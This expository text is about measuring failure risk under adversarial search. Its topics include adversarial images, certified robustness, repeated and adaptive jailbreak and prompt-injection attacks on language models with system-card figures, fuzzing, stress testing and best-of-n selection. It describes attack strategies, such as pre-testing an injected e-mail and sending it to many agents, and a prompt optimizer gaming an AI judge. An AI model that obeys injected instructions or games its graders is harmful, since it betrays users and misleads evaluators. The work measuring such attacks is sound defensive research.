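| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The best CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on adversarially altered images is far below the 94% that the distribution of photographs seems to allow. Most robust classifiers are made by adversarial training, in which developers alter images to fool the network during training and teach it the correct answers for them. This usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

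### Why people seem less affected

People also make mistakes, so if every imperfect classifier had errors close to most inputs, small changes to an image should fool people too. One reason people seem immune is that an attacker can use a network's internal calculations to find the most damaging change, but cannot do this with a brain. Researchers have to design the change on a network and then test whether it works on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that such changes made most people less accurate when they saw the images only briefly. A comparison with the same patterns flipped vertically suggested that the drop in accuracy depended on the specific pattern and not only on added noise.

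*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a much larger effect from changes designed on adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. Changes designed on an ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but changes of the same size designed on an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

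These changes were ten times larger than those the network had been trained to withstand, though still small compared with the distance between two typical photographs. The changes also had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected the networks. If most people now see a cat, it is debatable whether they are mistaken or the picture has become a picture of a cat.

Robust networks are also poor stand-ins for people in some respects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. On these images, a classifier's answers matched an individual person's about half the time, no better than chance, while the majority answer of other people matched that person's about 86% of the time. An attack that could use the brain's workings might therefore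 find smaller changes that fool people, but nobody can run that test.

### Small changes as a threat model

In the usual test, the adversary receives a random image and must stay within a fixed distance of it, inside what is called a *perturbation ball*. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that real attackers seldom face this restriction. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers only want to see the fight. Spammers make their images from scratch. Knocking over a stop sign is an easier way to hide it from a self-driving car than altering it subtly. The paper reports looking for a real system whose attackers would need changes that people cannot detect, and finding none.

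Distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually takes it far outside the ball. Defences that lower accuracy on ordinary images also help an attacker who submits such images until one is misclassified, which is the first step of a replay attack. In one comparison the paper reproduces, a robust classifier was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

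The objection is a persuasive criticism of defences, but the attacks still matter. A system that fails on changes inside a small ball also fails against an attacker who can make other changes as well. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only changes inside the ball, and often only those a particular attack tried. By 2018, stronger attacks had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their designers had reported.

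### Certificates

*Certified robustness* removes the dependence on a particular attack. For an input $x$, a certificate gives a radius $r$ and guarantees that the classifier's answer $f$ stays the same throughout the ball:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r \;\Rightarrow\; f(x')=f(x).$$

One method works through the network layer by layer to calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. Another, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

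Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that the certificate guarantees the answer stays constant, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would be certified on all of them. Researchers in a laboratory test know the correct label and start from the unaltered image, but a deployed system receives only what the attacker sends and may certify a wrong answer for an altered image.

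What a certificate covers also depends on how it measures distance. If it covers changes up to a Euclidean distance of $r$, it covers a simultaneous change to all $d$ pixel values only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$ each. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a certificate of radius 2 covers a change of about 0.005 per value, a third of what the ImageNet test above allows.

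Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, and that attackers who can see the certificates will learn where not to search. They acknowledge the counterargument that partial protection is better than none. That seems right when the threat model confines the attacker to the ball around a correctly classified image. But certified accuracy is normally an average over ordinary test images, so an attacker who can choose the starting image can pick one without a certificate.

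## Repeated and adaptive attacks on language models

People who attack language models write their own text, so they aren't limited to small perturbations of an existing input, and they can usually try again after a refusal. In a *jailbreak*, a user tries to get an answer that the model's developers trained it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides an instruction in an e-mail, web page or file, where somebody else's AI agent may read it and carry it out. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. A defender who knows only the success rate for single attempts can therefore infer little about how likely an attacker is to succeed after many.

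### Requests with unequal chances

If an attack had the same chance $p$ on every harmful request, ASR@N, the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, would be $1-(1-p)^N$. In practice a model may answer one request on every second attempt and another once in ten thousand. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Mingqian Feng and colleagues, gives each request its own success chance $\theta$ and averages over the requests:

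$$\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-\theta)^N\right].$$

At $N = 1$ this is the average of $\theta$. At larger $N$ it depends mostly on how many requests have a $\theta$ close to zero, because those are the requests where all $N$ attempts are most likely to fail.

Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ follows a Beta($\alpha$, $\beta$) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with average $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The share of requests that survive $N$ attempts is then

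$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^N\right] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$, the gamma function, extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$ the second factor is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Making ten times as many attempts divides the share of surviving requests by $10^{\alpha}$. That is a factor of 2.5 for $\alpha = 0.4$, but only 1.1 for $\alpha = 0.04$. (A remark in the paper that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth has this backwards.)

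The table compares three sets of requests on which a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 9.1% | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(0.04, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 17% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% | 25% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% | 31% |

Under Beta(0.4, 4), about 12% of requests have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Under Beta(0.04, 0.4), about 70% do, but the average is still 9.1% because another 8% of requests succeed more than half the time. So the single-attempt average does not determine the risk, even when the attacker only repeats requests.

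For a given average success rate, ASR@N is always lower when the chance of success varies between requests, because repeating a request adds little if it is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail. This helps a defender if the attacker needs an answer to one particular request. But an attacker who would accept any of several answers can move to a new request after each failure. If the chances follow a Beta(0.04, 0.4) distribution, ten attempts at the same request succeed at least once 17% of the time, while one attempt at each of ten different requests succeeds at least once 61% of the time.

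Real models show the same flattening. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred.

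### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues tested their formula on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automatic judges that decided whether an answer was harmful. They made $n = 100$ attempts per request, estimated $\alpha$ from the results, and extended the observed success rate to $N = 1{,}000$:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

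These forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and by 6 points in the worst case. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for blind repetition, was off by 12.04 points on average. It assumes that a request that failed in all 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and only a 14% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

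The ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed as the number of attempts grew. One attack altered the text of each request at random, and the other used a model trained to write attacks. The trained model did better on a single attempt, but the random alterations were ahead by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, they succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model. A developer who ranked the attacks by single-attempt results would have misjudged which was more dangerous when used by an attacker willing to try many times.

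The estimate of $\alpha$ is specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Changing only the judge lowered one of the results at 1,000 attempts from 97.6% to 88.0%. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, after trying either a fixed collection of attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose a method they expected to work against each defence and revised the attacks based on the system's responses. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

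The table gives some of their results for prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is a standard template. The adaptive attack is an automated search that could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
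| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| MELON (runs the task twice and compares the actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| PIGuard (filters suspected injections) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without defences, so its results could not show whether the defences helped. Some of them did help against the adaptive search, although none came close to stopping it. Successful searches were also short. The median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the cases in the table.

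Knowing how the defence worked also helped the attacker. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search got past MELON 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a prize contest with more than 500 participants. Together the contestants broke all 29 of the scenarios that the automated search had also attempted, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favors the humans because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and only one of them had to succeed. The best contestant among those who attempted all 29 broke 75%. Automated attackers have improved since then. OpenAI reports that its attack model, GPT-Red, succeeded on 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers.

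Fixed tests give such different results because they consist of attacks that people have already found. The success rate on such a test is an average $Q_{\text{past}}(F)$, where $Q_{\text{past}}$ is the distribution of past attacks and $F$ is the failure set. Developers can reduce this average to zero by training a system to withstand those attacks and similar ones, while leaving the rest of $F$ unchanged. New attackers have no reason to draw from $Q_{\text{past}}$, and if the test is public, they have a good reason to avoid it. A bound on the density ratio doesn't help either, because a new attack may have probability zero under $Q_{\text{past}}$.

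A model's score on an attack benchmark depends partly on which models the attacks were written for. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 prompt injections from public contests, selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, explains that models typically do worse on the benchmark if contestants attacked them directly, because people tailor attacks to their targets. Anthropic therefore leaves those models out of its comparison.

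Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat, and a system that fails one has a weakness that any attacker can look up. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that filters that stop only familiar attacks are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. However, passing a fixed test is mostly evidence that a system can resist those attackers.

### Success by number of attempts in system cards

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's September 2026 system card gives Fable 5.1 a rate of 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the rates are 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. Among other developers' models, the best had a rate of 9.2% at fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an upgraded model in November.

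The card also contains a test with an adaptive attacker, Gray Swan's Shade, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic reports results for two versions of Shade on the same scenarios. Gray Swan trained the newer one for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below are for models that reason before answering, without added prompt injection detectors.

| Model | Older Shade, successful attempts | Older Shade, scenarios broken | Newer Shade, successful attempts | Newer Shade, scenarios broken |
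|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

A better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%, and reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 figures need some care because an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over whenever a safety filter flags a request as related to hacking. All of the newer Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 came from the older model's answers, but users of the product are still exposed to those attacks.

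The difference between counting attempts and counting scenarios matters most when a defence works part of the time. Switching on prompt-injection detectors cut the newer Shade's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios. The detectors would have stopped most attackers limited to one attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts would have succeeded in every scenario.

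Other system cards are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that prompt injections succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963 against known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that hidden instructions had an average success rate of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and that this is a share of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use.

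A published success rate shows that an attacker with a given skill, access and budget can do at least this well on the scenarios tested. It sets no upper limit on how often a better attacker could succeed, as the two versions of Shade demonstrate. Estimating the probability of a breach would also require knowing how many people will attack, what they want and how often they can try.

### What an attack costs

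Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive. Shade trained on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt, which is a good reason not to treat 90.93% as a forecast. How much protection these limits offer depends on the resources each attempt requires and what happens after one fails.

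In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure how much computation an attack takes. They plot the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds against the average number of arithmetic operations per request, including those performed by the target model, the automatic judge and any model that writes the attacks. They use this curve to find how much computation the attack needs to succeed on half the requests.

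In the Qwen2.5 family of open models, the computation needed for an attack depended heavily on the method. A gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internal calculations, took 20 trillion operations on the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 400 trillion on a model with 7 billion. For an attack based on ready-made templates, the increase was only from 8 to 23 trillion. After ten queries, the template attack succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to the larger one. An attacker can choose the method that needs less computation, so in practice the larger model takes 2.8 times as much computation to attack, rather than 20 times.

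Further training did not always increase the computation an attack needed. The template attack needed 52 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests against one version of the model Tulu 3, but only 26 trillion after two more stages of training. In a model with special safety training, the computation needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request, so an average over all of them would hide how little the easiest kind needed.

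Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should try to make attacks take more effort than they are worth instead of aiming for perfect robustness, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. This is sensible, but the attacks in their experiments took far too little effort to deter anyone. Even the slowest runs took about ten hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. The experiments covered only open models with at most 8 billion parameters and allowed at most ten queries, so the effort needed to attack larger commercial systems may be very different.

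### Limiting and detecting attempts

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, count calls to the target model instead of computation, because each extra call gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. Their score takes up to 20% off each success, depending on how many extra calls it needed. Against the open model Zephyr-7b, this penalty lowered the success rate of an attack that allowed 20 steps from 60% to 48%, and left a one-step attack at 61%. Menon and Cheng chose the 20% maximum themselves and did not test any method of detection.

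Real detection could have a much larger effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $\theta$, and after each failure there is a probability $d$ that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out. The attacker's chance of succeeding before that happens is

$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + d - \theta d}.$$

With $\theta = 0.1\%$ and $d = 5\%$, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being banned is about 2%, however many attempts they are prepared to make. Without detection, a thousand attempts would succeed 63% of the time. A low success rate per attempt therefore protects much better when failed attempts can get the attacker banned. But if a banned attacker can open another account, about 35 accounts are enough for an even chance of success.

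Attackers can also develop their attacks where the defender cannot see them. Ehghaghi and colleagues designed attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on the larger Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed commercial system. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and using more computation on the small model did not raise this rate much. Practising on a poor substitute therefore has limits, but an attacker who can rent the same commercial model as the victim can practise on a much closer match.

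An attacker can try prompt injections on one account until one works, then use it against other people. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarizes it. If the attacker has already tested the e-mail on their own account, each victim receives only one attempt, so a limit on attempts per victim is never reached.

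## Testing tools that search for failures

A system's owners can search for its failures before an attacker does. Their testing tools, like an attacker, look for inputs that cause failures, so the share of tests that fail is not an estimate of the failure probability $p$.

### Fuzzing

A *fuzzer* feeds a program a stream of machine-made inputs and watches for crashes. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which code each input reaches, and repeats a short loop:

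1. Pick a saved input and change it at random, for instance by altering one byte.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the program crashes, report the input. If the input reached new code, save it for further changes. Otherwise discard it.

Suppose a program crashes only on files that begin with eight particular bytes, and it checks them one at a time, stopping at the first wrong one. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a random file has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of causing the crash. But each correct byte takes the program to a new check, so the fuzzer saves the file and can find the bytes one at a time. If it always alters one of the first eight bytes of its newest saved file, each run has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the next byte right, and it needs 16,384 runs on average to cause the crash.

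Running a faulty line of code doesn't always reveal the fault. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times. The line may fail only for certain values, and a record of which lines ran doesn't show which values the tools tried. A crash proves that a fault exists, but many faults produce wrong results without a crash, so *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes crash checks as sound but incomplete.

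### Adaptive stress testing

Cars and aircraft usually fail after a sequence of events, such as a pedestrian stepping out just as a sensor misjudges the distance. In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls these events in a simulator and looks for the likeliest sequence that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

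$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E,$$

where $a_i$ is what the environment does at step $i$, $s_i$ is the resulting situation, and $E$ contains the situations that count as failures. At each step the algorithm picks an event, and the simulator returns the event's probability and whether a failure has occurred. The algorithm learns from many such runs which events lead to a failure without being too improbable.

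In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) applied the method to a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system and searched for the most likely near misses. A variant looks for situations where one system fails and another does not, which helps engineers check whether a new version is worse than the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In that study, deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, found more probable failures than the earlier tree search did, and with less effort.

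Rewarding the search algorithm for probable events may teach it to choose only ordinary events and never reach a failure. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, addressed this by using Go-Explore, an algorithm built for problems in which rewards give little guidance. In a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian, Go-Explore found failures that other learning methods missed, without hints such as the car's distance from the pedestrian.

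### What a found failure proves

A found failure proves that the failure set $F$ is not empty. It also proves that $p \ge D(x)$, where $x$ is the failing input, but this bound is rarely useful because ordinary use may produce that exact input once in a trillion times or, if it is a garbled file from a fuzzer, never. Counting the failures doesn't help either, because a thousand crashing files may all never occur in ordinary use.

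A tool can still recover $p$ if it knows how much more often it tries each input than ordinary use does. It draws inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from its own distribution $Q$, and multiplies each failure by the inverse of the density ratio:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if test $t$ fails and 0 if it does not. This is *importance weighting*. An input that the tool tries 500 times too often counts for a five-hundredth of a failure, so on average the two effects cancel and $\hat p$ equals $p$.

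Suppose one car trip in 1,000 takes place in fog, and a self-driving car crashes on 1% of foggy trips and on no others. It crashes on 1 trip in 100,000 overall, so 10,000 random trips would probably show no crash at all. A tester instead simulates 10,000 trips, half of them foggy, and the car crashes on about 50 of the 5,000 foggy trips. Fog is 500 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The 50 crashes therefore count as 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

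Now suppose the car also crashes on 2% of trips with a low sun ahead, and these make up another 1 in 1,000 trips. The true failure probability is then 3 in 100,000. If the simulator never produces a low sun, the estimate stays at 1 in 100,000 no matter how many trips the tester runs. In general, the estimate is too low by the probability of the part of $F$ that the tool cannot reach.

The error is less obvious when the tool reaches a part of $F$ too rarely. Suppose the simulator produces a low sun on one trip in 100,000, a hundredth of the real rate. Each crash in low sun then counts as 100 crashes. If testers run batches of 10,000 trips, only about one batch in 500 will contain such a crash, and that batch will give an estimate of about 1%, over 300 times too high. Nearly all the other batches will give about a third of the true value. The average over many batches is correct, but a tester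 who runs one batch will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

### A learned failure predictor

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used importance weighting to test two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent's whole training took.

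Researchers at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from each starting condition. The finished agents failed too rarely for the network to learn from, so the researchers used data from earlier in the agents' training, when failures were more common. They then drew many starting conditions from the ordinary distribution and ran the agent from the one the network rated most likely to lead to failure. This saved time because rating a starting condition is much faster than running the simulation. Choosing among $N$ draws can raise the failure rate at most $N$-fold, so raising it from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 33 requires choosing among at least 3,300 conditions per run.

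| | Car, random testing | Car, with predictor | Humanoid, random testing | Humanoid, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average runs to find one failure, typical agent | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Runs to estimate $p$ within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the typical agent, finding a failure took 198 times fewer runs with the car and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. Estimating $p$ took only 14 and 34 times fewer runs, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one. A simpler method, restarting the agent from conditions that had made it fail during training, was often better than random testing. It found no failures for one humanoid agent, because the agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it still failed on others.

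The predictor also helped choose between agents. Of 50 humanoid agents compared by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test couldn't rank those 36. Testing with the predictor exposed the weak agents quickly and led to the selection of an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will often be too low if the predictor underrates some dangerous conditions, as in the low-sun example. They argue that a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overrates the danger instead. They were able to check the humanoid results against 20 million random runs, which is possible in a fast simulation but not with a real car. Engineers most need a predictor when they can't do enough random testing, which is also when they are least able to find out what it missed.

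### A likely failure is not a likely kind of failure

The perception software in a self-driving car reports where other vehicles are, and a *motion planner* decides how to drive. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for perception errors that make a planner crash the car. They fitted a statistical model to the errors of a real object detector and tuned the driving system until 100 random samples from this model caused no collision in any of their five simulated scenarios.

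The search first hid a vehicle from the planner and found the shortest disappearance that still caused a crash. It then replaced missed detections, a few at a time, with small errors in position and angle, keeping only changes that improved the perception score and still led to a crash. In one left turn, the car crashed after a single missed detection out of 390, with position errors that averaged six centimetres. Most of the crashes came from perception that scored better than 99% of the detector's real output.

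The error model also rated these failures as likely, typically more likely than at least 95% of the real detector's error sequences. Yet none had appeared in the random samples. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time shows how both can be true. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any one sequence with ten tails is much less likely, but there are 17 trillion of them, so 100 flips will normally include about ten tails.

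For the car, the risk is the total probability of all error sequences that cause a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues say nobody can compute this total in practice. Small random changes to the errors they found usually prevented the crash, which suggests that each failure occupies a small region, but there may be a great many such regions. A hundred random samples without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3% per scenario, and even that is optimistic if the same samples guided the tuning. Adaptive stress testing has the same limitation, since it returns the most likely path to failure, not the total probability of all such paths.

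The researchers see an advantage in separating the search for crashes from the estimate of their probability. Every error model is partly wrong, but a crash the search finds can still reveal a weakness in the planner when the model's probabilities are unreliable.

### Residual risk

When a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a failure, its owners have to decide whether to stop. The *residual risk* is the chance that the next input would reveal a failure. If $n$ independent random inputs have produced no failures, the residual risk is below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence.

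*STADS* (2018) borrows methods from ecology and treats each path through a program as a species. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. If 50 of a million inputs each took a path that no other input took, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking a new path.

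These estimates assume that the chance of a discovery doesn't depend on earlier results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this holds for fuzzers without feedback but fails for guided ones, whose chance of finding a flaw is supposed to increase as they run. In the eight-byte example, the fuzzer has found seven bytes after 14,336 runs on average, without a crash. The $3/n$ rule puts the residual risk below 1 in 4,800, but the real chance of a crash on the next run is 1 in 2,048. With sixteen bytes, the real chance would be five times the rule's upper limit. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes research that found that existing methods significantly understated the residual risk of guided fuzzing in practice.

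The bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer, and *STADS* observed this over the first 48 hours of one fuzzing run. This is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer stuck at a difficult check also stops making discoveries, and may make many more once it passes the check. *Assurances in Software Testing* suggests corrections like those ecologists use when they find a rare plant and then search nearby. The ecologists give less weight to plants that their method was more likely to find, as in importance weighting.

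*Mutation Analysis* proposes planting small artificial faults in the program and counting how many the fuzzer misses. This would reveal a fuzzer that runs lines containing faults without detecting them. The method can rank programs by how many defects probably remain, but it doesn't produce a probability.

Even a perfect estimate of residual risk would apply only to the fuzzer's own inputs. In the eight-byte example, just before the fuzzer finds the crash, its next run has a 1 in 2,048 chance of triggering it. A random file still has a 1 in 18 quintillion chance, and an attacker who has read the code will trigger the crash on the first attempt.

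### The 2026 surge in recorded vulnerabilities

Software companies and researchers record security flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Google's monthly count of disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

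Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. Much of the code had not changed. Anthropic reports that many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and that the oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. Such flaws were already in $F$ and entered the catalogue when somebody found a better way to search.

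AI's share of the increase is hard to measure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted only 1,061 flaws formally attributed to AI-assisted discovery. This is probably an undercount, since people who report flaws need not name their tools. Anthropic's own search programme, Glasswing, accounted for 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Changes in reporting also affect the count. Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) found that the count for January to April was 46.3% above forecast and traced almost all of the excess to two organizations. Gamblin ruled out a sudden decline in software security as the cause.

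The number of flaws that attackers have used rose along with the total, and their share stayed at about 1.4%. But the catalogue lists each flaw once, whether it affects a million users a day or nobody, so the number of entries could double without any change in how often software fails in ordinary use. The OpenBSD flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it remotely, and it went unrecorded for 27 years.

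## Optimizers that select a system's errors

A fuzzer looks for failures on purpose, but a search for good outputs can find them too. Suppose a company samples $n$ answers from a language model and returns the one that an automatic grader scores highest (best-of-$n$ sampling). Answers that the grader overrates are more likely to score highest, so they make up a larger share of the answers the company returns than of the answers the model writes.

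### One wrong score in a thousand

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and the grader gives it the highest possible score. The grader scores all other answers correctly, and none of them gets the highest score. The company then returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the sampled answers is bad. For $n$ independently sampled answers, the chance of returning a bad one is $1-0.999^n$.

| Answers sampled | Chance that the returned answer is bad |
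|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

This grader is 99.9% accurate on a random test set, but that figure doesn't distinguish scores that are too high from scores that are too low. If the grader had given the bad answers its lowest score instead, its accuracy would be the same and the company would practically never return one.

An optimizer can exploit a grader's weaknesses without any information about them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that automatically revised the prompt of a model that identified defects. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change the model's precision at identifying defects. The acceptance rate rose because the model began to use vocabulary that made the judge more likely to accept an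 explanation.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection exaggerates scores even when the grader makes no gross errors. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies this effect in business decisions. In one example, an analyst compares three projects that are all worth zero. The analyst's estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so each estimate is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 30 worthless projects the expected shortfall is 2.0, and with 1,000 it is 3.2.

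The effect is smaller when the projects' true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. All of these figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the original article's disappointment figures too low.

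Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what is typical for such projects. If true values follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the error has variance $s^2$, the best guess after seeing an estimate $v$ is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(v-m).$$

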